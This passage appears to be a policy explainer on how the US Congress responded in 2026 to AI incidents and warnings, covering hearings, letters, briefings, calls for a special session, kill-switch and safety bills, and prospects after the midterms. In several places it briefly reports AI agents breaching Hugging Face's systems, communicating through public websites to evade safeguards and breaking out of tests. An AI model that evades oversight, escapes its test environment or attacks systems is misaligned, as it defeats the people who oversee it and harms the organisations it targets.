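| Hugging Face breach, July | Models compromised a company's systems | AI Kill Switch Act, Stop Rogue AI Act | The first was in committee; its sponsors wanted a vote |
| Warnings by Coxon and Amodei, September | Insiders said that worse could follow | Kill switches, testing, a ban on superintelligence | One senator blocked Kennedy's bill; the others had no floor vote |
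| Nvidia scandal, October and November | Officials suspected a Chinese intelligence operation | Several chip-export bills | Negotiators were discussing them for the NDAA |

Neither the export bills nor the frontier safety bills were law by early December, but only the export bills' sponsors had reached negotiations over the text of a bill Congress expected to pass.

### What each tool can compel

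After an event, members of Congress have several ways to keep attention on it and learn more. These differ in whether the majority party must agree and whether the company must answer.

| Tool | Does it need the majority? | Can it force an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Yes, because a chair schedules it | Only with a subpoena |
| Investigation by a chair | Yes, because chairs come from the majority | Only with a subpoena |
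| Letter from any other member | No | No |
| Classified briefing for all senators | It needs the administration and usually the majority leader | No |
| Private briefing by outside experts | No | No |

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most House committees let the chair issue one alone, while Senate committees usually require a vote or an agreement between the chair and the senior minority member. If a witness refuses to comply, the full House or Senate can vote to hold the witness in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute, though its prosecutors answer to the President and may decline.

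Public hearings give lawmakers, witnesses and reporters a shared set of facts. In September 2025, grieving parents told a Senate Judiciary panel that AI chatbots had encouraged their children to take their own lives, Common Dreams reported. Hawley chaired the hearing, and the following month he and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on AI companions for children. The next day, Character.AI, a chatbot company that one of the parents had sued, announced that it would bar minors from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

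The hearing probably contributed to both. Hawley later said parents' accounts had convinced him Congress had to act. Character.AI also faced lawsuits, so Congress may not have been its main concern. But companies can change a product within days, so a hearing can have practical results long before a bill passes.

The parents testified about harm that had already happened to people senators could see, and the remedy was easy to explain. Frontier safety hearings usually lack both advantages. Sam Altman's 2023 testimony was also famous, but he described a future danger and proposed a licensing agency that most senators did not support.

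Leaders can also hold a hearing while pursuing the opposite policy. On November 18, 2025, a House Energy and Commerce panel heard about the risks of chatbots the same day Steve Scalise said Republicans might use the defense bill to stop states from regulating AI. Lori Trahan told her colleagues to "say in public what you are pushing in private."

**Rep. Greg Casar's request for testimony under oath** shows how much hearings depend on the majority party. On August 10, he and 18 other House members, all Democrats, asked Johnson to immediately arrange open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Casar's office, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). They wanted to know what had caused the escapes and whether the companies had been negligent.

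An oath exposes a witness to prosecution for perjury, but lying to an authorized congressional investigation is a crime even without one, so the oath adds less than it seems to. Public questioning was the more valuable part of the request, since an executive who refuses to answer has to do so on camera. Casar's group could not schedule a hearing, though. Once a House committee holds a hearing, its minority members can insist on at least one day for their own witnesses, but they can't make the chair hold one. The Straits Times reported that Johnson preferred for Congress to sit down with top AI executives, an idea he had raised with Trump. Executives would face fewer risks in such a meeting than in a sworn public hearing.

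Letters take little effort to send, so many members sent them. On September 9, Hawley told Altman that the Senate subcommittee he led was investigating the Hugging Face breach. He asked 16 questions and gave Altman until October 1 to provide answers and records. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he used the recent warnings about existential risk to bolster his case. Blumenthal wrote separately about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to communicate and evade safeguards. Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models.

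Only Hawley wrote as a chair backed by an investigation. Blumenthal and Van Hollen were in the minority and had to rely on embarrassing OpenAI. The company's spokesperson replied to the senators' inquiries by pointing to the detailed report it had already published, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that the company would fully comply with Hawley. House members had asked for its internal incident logs by August 24, and OpenAI gave them only some of the material, a week late. The magazine was not neutral, since its parent organization was suing OpenAI, but the missed deadline is a fair reason for doubt. The comparison is imperfect because the House members could not threaten a subpoena, while a Senate chair could at least try to get one.

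Casar also complained that OpenAI had chosen the outside investigators whose report it cited, and that they had only six days of supervised access. If so, the report can't replace documents that Congress obtains for itself. Hawley's questions were therefore useful even if he never wrote another bill. He asked for every earlier case in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of tests, and legislators need to know how common such escapes are before deciding what to require.

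**Classified briefings** can cover subjects that a public hearing can't, such as how foreign hackers might use a model. On September 14, Schumer demanded one for all senators. As minority leader he could not order one, and the administration that would provide the briefers thought the danger was exaggerated. A briefing might persuade senators, but it could not build much public pressure, because they can't repeat what they learn to voters or use it openly against a colleague who wants to wait.

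**Sanders's closed briefing** needed no one's permission because he just invited his colleagues. He told them it would cover the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The speakers for September 16 were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

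Hinton told members of Congress that they might have only a year to put safeguards in place before humans lost control of AI. He said researchers used to expect superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, but many now expected it within a few years, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a Turkish report based on NBC's coverage. Sanders said afterwards that members felt a growing urgency.

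The briefing had no visible effect on the votes Sanders needed. Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill the same day. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Sanders and Casar unveiled their own bill on September 23. But they had announced it almost two weeks before the briefing and still had no Republican lead partner. A private session might nonetheless help a senator who is embarrassed to ask basic questions in public.

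Hickok and Rotenberg, both veteran witnesses before Congress, argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that closed-door meetings contributed to Congress's earlier failure on AI legislation. They write that Schumer's nine private forums in 2023 gave technology executives unusual access to senators, left no full public record, and ended in a report that emphasized funding over guardrails. Without public hearings, in their view, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the reasons to act on them.

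Their complaint about the missing record is convincing, since nobody outside could check what the executives claimed. Their explanation for the lack of laws is weaker, because Altman's 2023 hearing and the April 2026 roundtable were both open and neither led to a frontier AI law. Public hearings may help build support for a bill, but a committee chair still has to schedule a markup.

Lawmakers can also use audits to uncover alarming, concrete failures before anyone gets hurt. In November, government watchdogs reported that the four most-used AI platforms had all generated plans for a terrorist attack when investigators asked them to. In response, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee was preparing hearings on AI, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, though holding them will depend on the senator becoming chair.

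### What the Patriot Act and the bank rescue had

Congress can pass major laws within weeks of a crisis. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2008, he signed a $700 billion rescue of the financial system 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.

Both laws passed under divided government. Democrats held the Senate in 2001 and both chambers in 2008, so disagreement between the parties does not by itself prevent fast action. Congress also passed the 2008 law, a major emergency measure, a month before an election, though Johnson's suspicion of an alarm raised close to an election is still a reason for caution.

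| | Patriot Act, 2001 | Bank rescue, 2008 | Frontier AI bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Attacks killed nearly 3,000 people | A major bank failed and lending froze | Models hacked companies; experts warned of much worse |
| The President | Asked for the law | Asked for the law | Opposed most new rules |
| Congressional leaders | Supported it in both parties | Supported it in both parties | Disagreed on whether and how to act |
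| Starting text | One proposal from the administration | One proposal from the administration | At least six competing proposals |
| Cost of delay | Many feared another attack | Markets fell as Congress hesitated | People disagreed about whether delay was dangerous |

Each administration also had ideas ready. The Justice Department had wanted some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers since the 1990s. Treasury officials had written the "Break the Glass" plan in April 2008, five months before they needed it. AI safety supporters had prepared too, so preparation alone can't explain the difference.

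The 2008 bank rescue shows how events can pressure Congress to act. On September 29, the House rejected the first version, 228 to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 778 points that day. On October 3, the House passed a revised version, 263 to 171. The Senate had added tax breaks and higher insurance for bank deposits, so the market fall was not the only reason for the change, but members who had voted no had also seen on television what delay could do to the market.

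The danger from frontier AI has no daily measure like that. When Congress left for its September recess without passing a law, its critics could point to no immediate harm from the delay. Supporters of a bill had to argue that waiting had raised the chance of a future disaster, which their colleagues could easily dispute.

Both crisis laws also gave new powers to a President who wanted them. Most AI safety bills would instead put duties on companies that Trump was trying to protect, and the FRONTIER Act would restrict how he could stop a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act is the partial exception, because it would give his Department of Homeland Security a new power. Hindustan Times noted that Trump had previously said he favored kill switches. If an incident changed his mind, he would probably find a bill of this kind easiest to accept.

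These two laws are famous because Congress acted, but many terrible events produce no law. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, an amendment to expand background checks for gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate and failed because it needed 60. President Obama supported the amendment, but organized opponents and the filibuster stopped it. A deadly AI incident could therefore make a safety law more likely, but not certain.

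### Are hurried laws badly made?

Opponents of rapid AI legislation can point to the same two crisis laws. In 2001, House leaders replaced an antiterrorism bill that the Judiciary Committee had approved unanimously with a new text shortly before the vote, and many members had no time to read it. Section 215 of the resulting USA PATRIOT Act let investigators obtain business records. The government later used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorized this.

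Haste explains only part of this. Congress renewed Section 215 in 2006, after years of debate, and the phone program continued. The 2001 law also set an expiration date for several surveillance powers, which forced Congress to reconsider them.

Treasury had asked for money to buy troubled mortgage assets, but within two weeks of the bank rescue's passage it announced that it would buy shares in banks instead, which the law's broad wording allowed. Critics thought Congress had handed over $700 billion without knowing what it would pay for, while supporters thought officials were adapting to a crisis that changed every day. The House's first rejection did not improve the bill much, but Congress had already added oversight bodies that Treasury had not asked for in its original three-page proposal.

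Johnson said on September 13 that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and these cases support some of his concern. His objection is less persuasive against bills that members had already published. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had been available for a year, which gave a chair worried about bad drafting enough time to hold a markup.

Publishing a bill doesn't test it as thoroughly as a committee markup does. In a markup, members with good staff could have noticed and fixed the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing. If Congress leaves such bills untouched until a disaster and then passes one in a week, the law could have the same faults as one written in a hurry, even if its text had been public for months.

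Some House members have started to prepare for the next AI incident. In November, George Whitesides of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Moran launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues reported that when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they plan to use contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to work out what happened and advise Congress. A caucus is voluntary and can't subpoena a company or approve a bill, but it could help members understand an incident within days and choose a fitting remedy.

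In October, Axios reported that AI company leaders expected a large cyberattack, possibly within six to twelve months, and were planning for a "public and political revolt" afterwards, according to Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had signed Casar's letter in August, replied that "it shouldn't take a catastrophe for Washington to regulate AI companies."

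## Who called for a special session on AI, and what came of it?

In September 2026, members of both parties asked Mike Johnson to hold a House session devoted to AI. On September 9, Anna Paulina Luna asked for a "special session on AI." Two days later, a group of Democrats asked him to bring the House back immediately and keep it in session. Johnson refused, and the House left for more than seven weeks without voting on a frontier AI bill.

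Luna asked Johnson for a special session, which, strictly speaking, only the President can call. But Johnson could have given her most of what she seemed to want.

### Who can call Congress back?

Article II, Section 3 of the Constitution lets the President, "on extraordinary Occasions, convene both Houses, or either of them." It doesn't define an extraordinary occasion, so the President decides what counts as one. Fox News (2026) counted 45 uses of this power, 27 of them to convene both chambers. George Washington first used it in 1791 to have the Senate consider nominations for posts in the new state of Vermont. Abraham Lincoln convened both chambers in 1861 after the attack on Fort Sumter.

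Harry Truman was the most recent president to call a special session, for July 26, 1948. The Senate history *Turnip Day Session* and the Heritage Foundation's *Convening of Congress* both give that date or month. Presidents stopped needing the power to convene Congress because Congress, which used to be away for half the year, now meets throughout the year. The Twentieth Amendment, ratified in 1933, moved the start of each session to January.

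It is unclear whether President Trump could have convened Congress during the 2026 recess. Neither chamber may adjourn for more than three days without the other's consent, so during a recess each usually holds a brief pro forma session every three days. In April 2026, some Republicans wanted Trump to summon Congress to end a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. Fox News argued that he couldn't, because a Congress that holds pro forma sessions is already in session. It relied on the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling in *NLRB v. Noel Canning*, in which Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that "the Senate is in session when it says it is."

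That case concerned a different power, the President's right to fill jobs while the Senate is away. The Justice Department's *The President's Authority to Convene the Senate* (1989) concluded that a President may convene the Senate during a break within a session. But the department was advising the President's own lawyer, and it wrote 25 years before the Supreme Court's ruling, so neither source settles the question. The question made no difference for AI, since Trump favored light regulation and had no reason to summon Congress to write new rules.

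**The Speaker** largely controls the House's calendar, so he can cancel a recess or call members back early without permission from the President or the Senate. In August 2020, Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the House back on a Saturday to vote on a bill about the Postal Service. The House passed it 257 to 150, but the Republican Senate never took it up. People often call a sitting like that a special session.

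**Members who disagree with the Speaker** can use a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. It is slow because House rules count the waiting periods in legislative days, which are usually days when the House meets:

1. The bill must have been in committee for 30 legislative days.
2. If supporters want to set the terms of debate, as they usually do, they write a separate resolution, which must wait seven legislative days in the Rules Committee.
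3. After the 218th member signs, they wait another seven legislative days.
4. A supporter then gives notice, and the Speaker has two legislative days to schedule the vote.

The House had four legislative days left when it returned on September 14. Even if 218 members had signed a petition that morning, the sitting would have ended before the waiting period after the last signature did. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act probably didn't qualify for a petition anyway, because their sponsors had introduced them on July 23 and the House had been in recess for most of the time since.

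A petition can succeed against a Speaker's wishes, but the Speaker can slow it further by keeping the House out of session. Supporters of releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein opened a petition on September 2, 2025. Johnson then kept the House out for almost eight weeks and would not swear in a new Democrat, Adelita Grijalva, until it returned. She supplied the 218th signature on November 12. The House passed the bill 427 to 1 six days later, 11 weeks after the petition opened.

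Luna knew the procedure well. Her own petition, to let new parents vote by proxy, had reached 218 signatures in March 2025.

| Route | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Special session in the strict sense | The President | He can't make Congress pass anything |
| Recalling the House or cancelling its recess | The Speaker | The Senate can ignore what the House passes |
| Discharge petition | 218 House members | Weeks of waiting, and it covers only the House |
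| Unanimous consent in the Senate | Any senator can ask | One objection stops it |

### The calls from Luna and Liccardo

Luna made her request in a post on X the day after Jacob Coxon resigned. The House was on recess that week. In the words CNA quoted, she did not name a bill she wanted the House to pass.

Sam Liccardo of California drafted a more detailed request. Solender (2026), in *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*, reported that fellow Democrats George Whitesides, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu had joined Liccardo by September 11. They wanted the House to come back immediately and "remain in session until Congress advances meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards."

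The word "advances" was ambiguous. Passing a law would have met the demand, but arguably so would a committee markup or a House vote. The four members named the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as bills that deserved debate and amendment, but said they would accept other proposals. This made the letter easier to sign for Democrats who favored different policies, but it also meant that 218 members could have fully agreed with the letter without having a bill to vote on.

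Besides the risk of extinction, House Democrats cited large cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop biological or chemical weapons, according to NBC Palm Springs' *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026). They also pointed to recent reports of misuse. Anthropic had just disclosed that it had banned an Iran-linked account that used its Claude models to recommend ways of targeting US naval forces. A Republican who thought the extinction warnings were absurd could still have worried about this kind of misuse.

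The request was also less drastic than it sounded. House leaders had scheduled two more weeks of work in late September, then cancelled them, which gave members more time to campaign. To bring members back for those two weeks, Johnson would only have had to restore the original schedule.

### Why Johnson refused

Johnson responded on CNN on September 13, before the House had returned. He said that if Congress "just races in and does some sort of emergency session," the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Straits Times reported that he also told lawmakers not to panic and to handle AI as they had handled earlier technologies. According to CBS News, he argued that Congress needed more time to get the policy right and that the companies were responsible for safety in the meantime.

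The need for more time is a poor reason to send members home. It justifies not voting in the first week of a session, but members could have used the extra weeks for the hearings and markups that careful legislation needs. Committees can also work while the House is away. The House Budget Committee held a field hearing in Dallas in late September, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on government spending, but Jay Obernolte was hoping for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act only after the House returned in November.

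The Democrats had tried to answer Johnson in advance by accepting that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but saying nobody could disagree that Congress had to act. Johnson disagreed that Congress had to act because he thought the companies could slow down without a law.

Little changed when both chambers returned. In *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*, Shutt (2026) described a brief sitting before members went back to campaigning. Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation* that by September 16 the Liccardo letter had grown from four signatures to 107, all from Democrats. That was about half of House Democrats. Johnson indicated the same day that the recess would go ahead.

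Luna's call and the Democrats' letter therefore never became a joint demand, although they asked for much the same thing. One likely reason is that a Republican who signed the Democrats' letter would have been criticizing the Speaker seven weeks before an election in which his majority was at risk. Obernolte and two other Republicans had already avoided this by signing a letter that asked for action without mentioning the recess. It also didn't help that Democrats used campaign language in their complaints, as when Liccardo said Johnson was "shutting down Congress for seven weeks."

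At a press conference on September 16 with Trahan, Lieu and Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer of Virginia said "many of us in both parties" wanted leaders to address AI seriously before they adjourned. Obernolte's letter is some evidence for this. But a longer session would have meant giving up weeks of campaigning, and no Republican besides Luna signed the demand for one.

The House left that week, with members due back on November 9.

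### Kennedy's request and Paul's offer

The Senate came closer to passing a bill. On the evening of September 16, Senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass his bill requiring a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The bill would have passed within minutes if no senator had objected.

Rand Paul objected. He wanted Congress to understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and he feared that an open-ended rule would apply to search engines and medical software, according to an Anadolu Agency report in The Express Tribune. He offered instead to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy turned this down as a further delay. The next day, Paul said Congress should hear from people in the industry and debate how to regulate it, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*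 (2026).

Paul's objection to the procedure was reasonable, because unanimous consent would have skipped the hearing and markup at which senators could have narrowed the bill. But Kennedy had reason to doubt the committee process, because neither the Senate's 2023 forums nor the House task force had led to a law on frontier models. The Express Tribune mentioned no deadline for Paul's committee and no promise of a vote on its findings.

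Paul's objection also mattered less than it seemed that night, because Kennedy's bill would have needed approval from the House, which was leaving the same week. The bill would have waited until at least November 9 unless Johnson had wanted to hurry it through.

### The White House accord

Johnson had said he preferred a meeting with AI executives to an emergency session. On September 29, he and several members of the Cabinet joined Trump for lunch at the White House with a group that included Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Amazon's Jeff Bezos. Later that day, the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," signed by Trump and technology executives, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

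The signers agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and listed steps for doing so. Johnson described the steps as strong internal controls with internal and external review. The commitment is voluntary. The signers wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations "over time," but set no date.

Johnson treated the accord as a reason to wait. He promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and would go on deliberating "in the days ahead." The House was then on recess for almost six more weeks. He did not say what he wanted in a future law.

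Executives signed the voluntary accord 20 days after Luna's call, sooner than any of the main bills could have taken effect. Outside reviewers might also find problems that a company's own staff had missed. But a company that breaks the commitment faces no fine, and an injured person or a state attorney general can't enforce it as they could a statute. When reporters asked Trump why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

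Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, gave the opposing view on the Senate floor that day. He said some of the companies were heading for the biggest stock market launches in history and asked whether they would voluntarily put safety ahead of their share price. His argument applies even to honest executives, because one who delays a model for safety may lose investors to a rival who doesn't, while a law would bind both. Thom Tillis was more hopeful about the meeting but saw it only as a way of "getting the process started." He thought the industry might end up with some kind of certification.

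Schatz was speaking in support of a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who asked for unanimous consent to pass it on the same day as the White House lunch. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) names it as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, with Schatz and Andy Kim of New Jersey as its other sponsors. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to:

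- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it
- put safety plans in place
- report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Ted Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He said he wanted a role for "independent judges" and that federal standards also had to address the "patchwork" of state laws. He warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner" and said he was still working on his own bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

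Cruz's objection is more revealing than Paul's because Cruz said he wanted a federal law and named his conditions, while Paul doubted that Congress knew enough to regulate AI at all. Warner called his bill "as pared down as possible," but leaving out state laws made it simpler only for Democrats and removed one of Cruz's main reasons to vote for a bill.

### Could a session have passed a law?

A longer sitting could certainly have passed some AI bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven bills carrying most of the broad AI package from Obernolte and Trahan had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by September 17. Johnson could have scheduled them within days. But that committee deals with federal research and technology programs, and the safety rules for frontier developers had gone to a different committee.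 The House could therefore have spent a week voting on AI bills without placing any new duties on companies like OpenAI.

The FRONTIER Act, which contained those duties, was not ready. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces of the package could then be combined into one bill for a floor vote in December. He called this "a frustratingly slow process," but he did not plan on a vote in September. Trahan sounded more confident at the September 16 press conference, saying, "We have legislative proposals ready. We just need the willpower to move them forward."

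Later events only partly support her. Lau and colleagues reported that by December 1, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override fewer state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A September session might have run into the same dispute, or it might have avoided it, because the two sponsors still agreed on a text then and Trahan had not yet gained bargaining power from her party's victory. If that added power explains the split, the weeks before the election were a better time for this compromise than the weeks after it.

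The Senate is a harder problem for supporters of a session, because it already had the extra time that Luna and Liccardo wanted for the House. It stayed in Washington for about two weeks after the House left, the last of them because Thune wanted to work on a bill about college athletes' pay for the use of their names and images, along with other unfinished business. In those two weeks, Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz still did not release a text, and their talks stalled, so a House bill would have reached a Senate that had floor time but no agreement.

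The Senate can act very quickly when senators agree. During the April shutdown, Thune passed a funding plan for the Department of Homeland Security at a pro forma session that was supposed to conduct no business. The Senate held pro forma sessions throughout October, according to MundoNow's *US Congress on Track to Be Least Productive* (2026). A bill that no senator opposed could therefore have passed during the recess, even with almost everyone away campaigning, but there was no time to debate a contested AI bill.

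It is hard to predict whether Trump would have vetoed an AI safety bill. His September 14 post against guardrails suggests that he would have vetoed a licensing system or a pause. He would also have had reason to reject the FRONTIER Act, which would limit how he could restrict a dangerous model. But none of the September reports describes him threatening to veto a particular bill. A day or so before the post, he had told reporters that "we can put guardrails," and he had previously supported kill switches. He might have accepted a bill like Kennedy's, which left control of the kill switch to the companies.

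Before the election, a session could therefore realistically have produced at most a House vote on a modest bill. That would still have been useful, because none of the Republicans who had warned about frontier AI had ever had to vote on a safety bill, and a recorded vote would have shown voters which of them meant it. It would also have given Johnson's members a difficult choice just before the election, which may be partly why he didn't want a vote.

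### Does a deadline create agreement?

Supporters of a session have a good reply to the complaint that no bill was ready, which is that negotiators rarely finish a bill until they have to, because each side hopes to get more by waiting. If members couldn't go home to campaign until they had advanced a bill, waiting would cut into their campaign time. Liccardo told Saxena that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, and he thought Congress could move quickly on those. A deadline might have pushed members to settle for those measures.

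Truman's presidency is a test of this idea because he called the same Republican Congress back twice. In 1947, Congress adjourned until January unless its leaders recalled it sooner, so the Justice Department (1947) had to consider whether the President could still call a special session. Truman called one for November. Congress approved emergency aid for Europe, which leading Republicans supported, but did much less about inflation, on which they disagreed with him.

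The 1948 session went worse. Truman's approval rating was 36 percent and he was less than four months from an election. He asked for action on housing, education and energy. Senator Robert Taft, a leading Republican, said the Senate would not "give that fellow anything," and Congress passed two bills that Truman considered inadequate. He then campaigned against the "Do Nothing Congress" and won. Truman had called both sessions under the same power and faced the same Republican majority, so the results differed mostly because of what Republican leaders were already willing to pass.

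Government funding shows how a deadline can work without a special session. If Congress misses the funding deadline, federal agencies shut down, so members of both parties lose something by refusing to agree. Even then, Congress often moves the deadline. Lawmakers left for the 2026 election with most agencies funded only until December 11.

A session on AI would have had a weaker penalty, because nothing would have shut down if the talks failed and a House majority could have voted to go home at any time. Members in safe seats would have lost little by missing a few weeks of campaigning. NEPM reported that many Democrats expected to win at least one chamber and appeared ready to wait for that. A deadline before the election therefore put less pressure on them to compromise than their own letter implied.

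Schatz instead told reporters on September 29 that if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, the Senate should come back and "deal with it," and that otherwise Congress should take up the issue in the lame-duck session. A disaster would create more pressure to act than a cancelled recess would, but Congress would then be writing the law in the hurried conditions that Johnson and Cruz said they wanted to avoid.

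### Florida's special session

In April 2026, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called legislators into a special session partly to regulate AI, a step Trump would not take in September. DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" had passed the state Senate by a large margin during the regular 60-day session, but the House never took it up. Orlando Weekly reported that this was mainly because of House Speaker Daniel Perez, who often feuded with DeSantis and sided with Trump's call for a single federal framework.

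The bill focused more on consumer protection and children than on frontier AI. It would stop companion chatbots from talking to minors without a parent's consent and require chatbots to frequently remind users that they are not talking to a human. Companies that failed to fix a violation within 45 days could face fines of $50,000. Parents could also opt their children out of using AI tools.

DeSantis had several advantages that supporters of a session in Washington lacked. He wanted the bill himself, the text was finished, and one chamber had already approved it. Many governors, unlike a President, can also limit what a special session discusses, according to the reference article *Extra Sessions*. He could also point to the criminal investigation that the state's attorney general had just opened into OpenAI over ChatGPT's exchanges with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

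Besides AI, the session's agenda included two divisive subjects, a new map of congressional districts and the repeal of vaccine mandates for children. Four days before it opened, DeSantis was publicly asking why House members were "siding with big tech" against Floridians. Calling the session had not been enough to change Perez's mind when Orlando Weekly reported on it that week. The Senate planned to file the same bill again, and DeSantis was still trying to persuade the House to consider it. The report is too early to show whether Perez later gave way.

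## What can pass after the 2026 midterm elections?

The House recessed in September without voting on a frontier AI bill. As a result of the November 3 elections, Democrats will control both chambers from January 3, 2027, and Mike Johnson will no longer decide which bills the House votes on. Democrats can then bring an AI safety bill to a vote whenever they agree on one, but Senate Republicans can filibuster it and President Trump can veto it.

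In early December, the AI measures closest to becoming law would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Negotiators had agreed to put these measures, which would place no safety duties on AI developers, in the annual defense bill.

### What the new majority can do

Democrats have won at least 259 House seats and Republicans at least 173. The Korea Times reported in late November that three races were still open, one in Minnesota and two in Louisiana. Democrats will have a 56 to 44 Senate majority after flipping nine Republican seats, their biggest midterm gain since 1958, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*. The 56 include two independents who caucus with them.

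The change of committee chairs matters most for AI bills. Maria Cantwell is in line to replace Ted Cruz as chair of Senate Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren is in line to lead House Science. If Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on House Energy and Commerce, become chairs of their committees, they will decide whether the FRONTIER Act gets a markup. None of these posts is official yet. In the House, a party committee recommends the chairs, the Democratic caucus votes on them, and the full House confirms the list in January, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026).

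Two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries to choose only chairs who would refuse money from technology super PACs and oppose federal preemption of stronger state rules (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). A chair who made that promise would have little to offer Republicans who want preemption.

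Chairs also usually control subpoenas. On the House Oversight and Judiciary committees, a chair only has to consult the senior Republican before issuing one. But the administration may resist. The White House counsel has already warned Robert Garcia, the likely Oversight chair, that his planned investigations could amount to "blatant criminality."

Jeffries, the likely Speaker, will decide how much floor time AI gets. The Democrats' 100-day agenda centers on living costs and oversight of the administration. Jeffries said voters would punish Congress for neglecting affordability, health care and immigration, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. By contrast, Schumer's office has promised to make AI "a top priority."

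### How many Republicans would a safety bill need?

The table compares the votes a bill needed in late October with those it will need from January. It assumes that every Democrat supports the bill, everyone votes, and Democrats finish with 259 House seats.

| Step | Extra votes needed, October 2026 | Extra votes needed, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House passage by simple majority | 3 | None, and 41 Democrats could vote no |
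| House passage under suspension of the rules | 75 | 31 |
| Senate vote to end debate | 13 | 4 |
| Senate passage after debate ends | 4 | None, and 5 Democrats could vote no |
| Override of a veto in the House | 75 | 31 |
| Override of a veto in the Senate | 20 | 11 |

If Democrats win all three open House seats, 28 Republicans would be enough for an override there.

Republican senators Cruz, John Thune, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have each backed some kind of federal rule for frontier AI. None of the four was up for election in 2026, so a coalition of exactly 60 is possible. But the rules they support differ, from Hawley's government tests to Kennedy's company-controlled switch. Democrats would need a text that all four accept, or other Republicans to replace those who don't. They would also need to keep Bernie Sanders, who thinks most of these ideas are too weak.

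Overriding a Trump veto looks out of reach for now. Eight House Republicans have joined a new caucus on AI safety. The total rises to 13 with Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act; Brian Fitzpatrick, who signed the September letter; Mike Lawler, who sponsored a bill on rogue AI agents; and Anna Paulina Luna. Even if all 13 return in January and vote to override, Democrats would be 18 votes short. Some of the 13 would probably vote for a safety bill but not for an override, because an override defies Trump much more publicly.

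Trump has shown little sign of softening his position. After the election he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence," his administration's name for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. His past support for kill switches is still the best reason to think he might sign a narrow bill.

### Why chip controls are ahead of safety rules

Three chip bills had reached final NDAA negotiations by early December. The descriptions below draw on The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

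| Bill | Sponsors include | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
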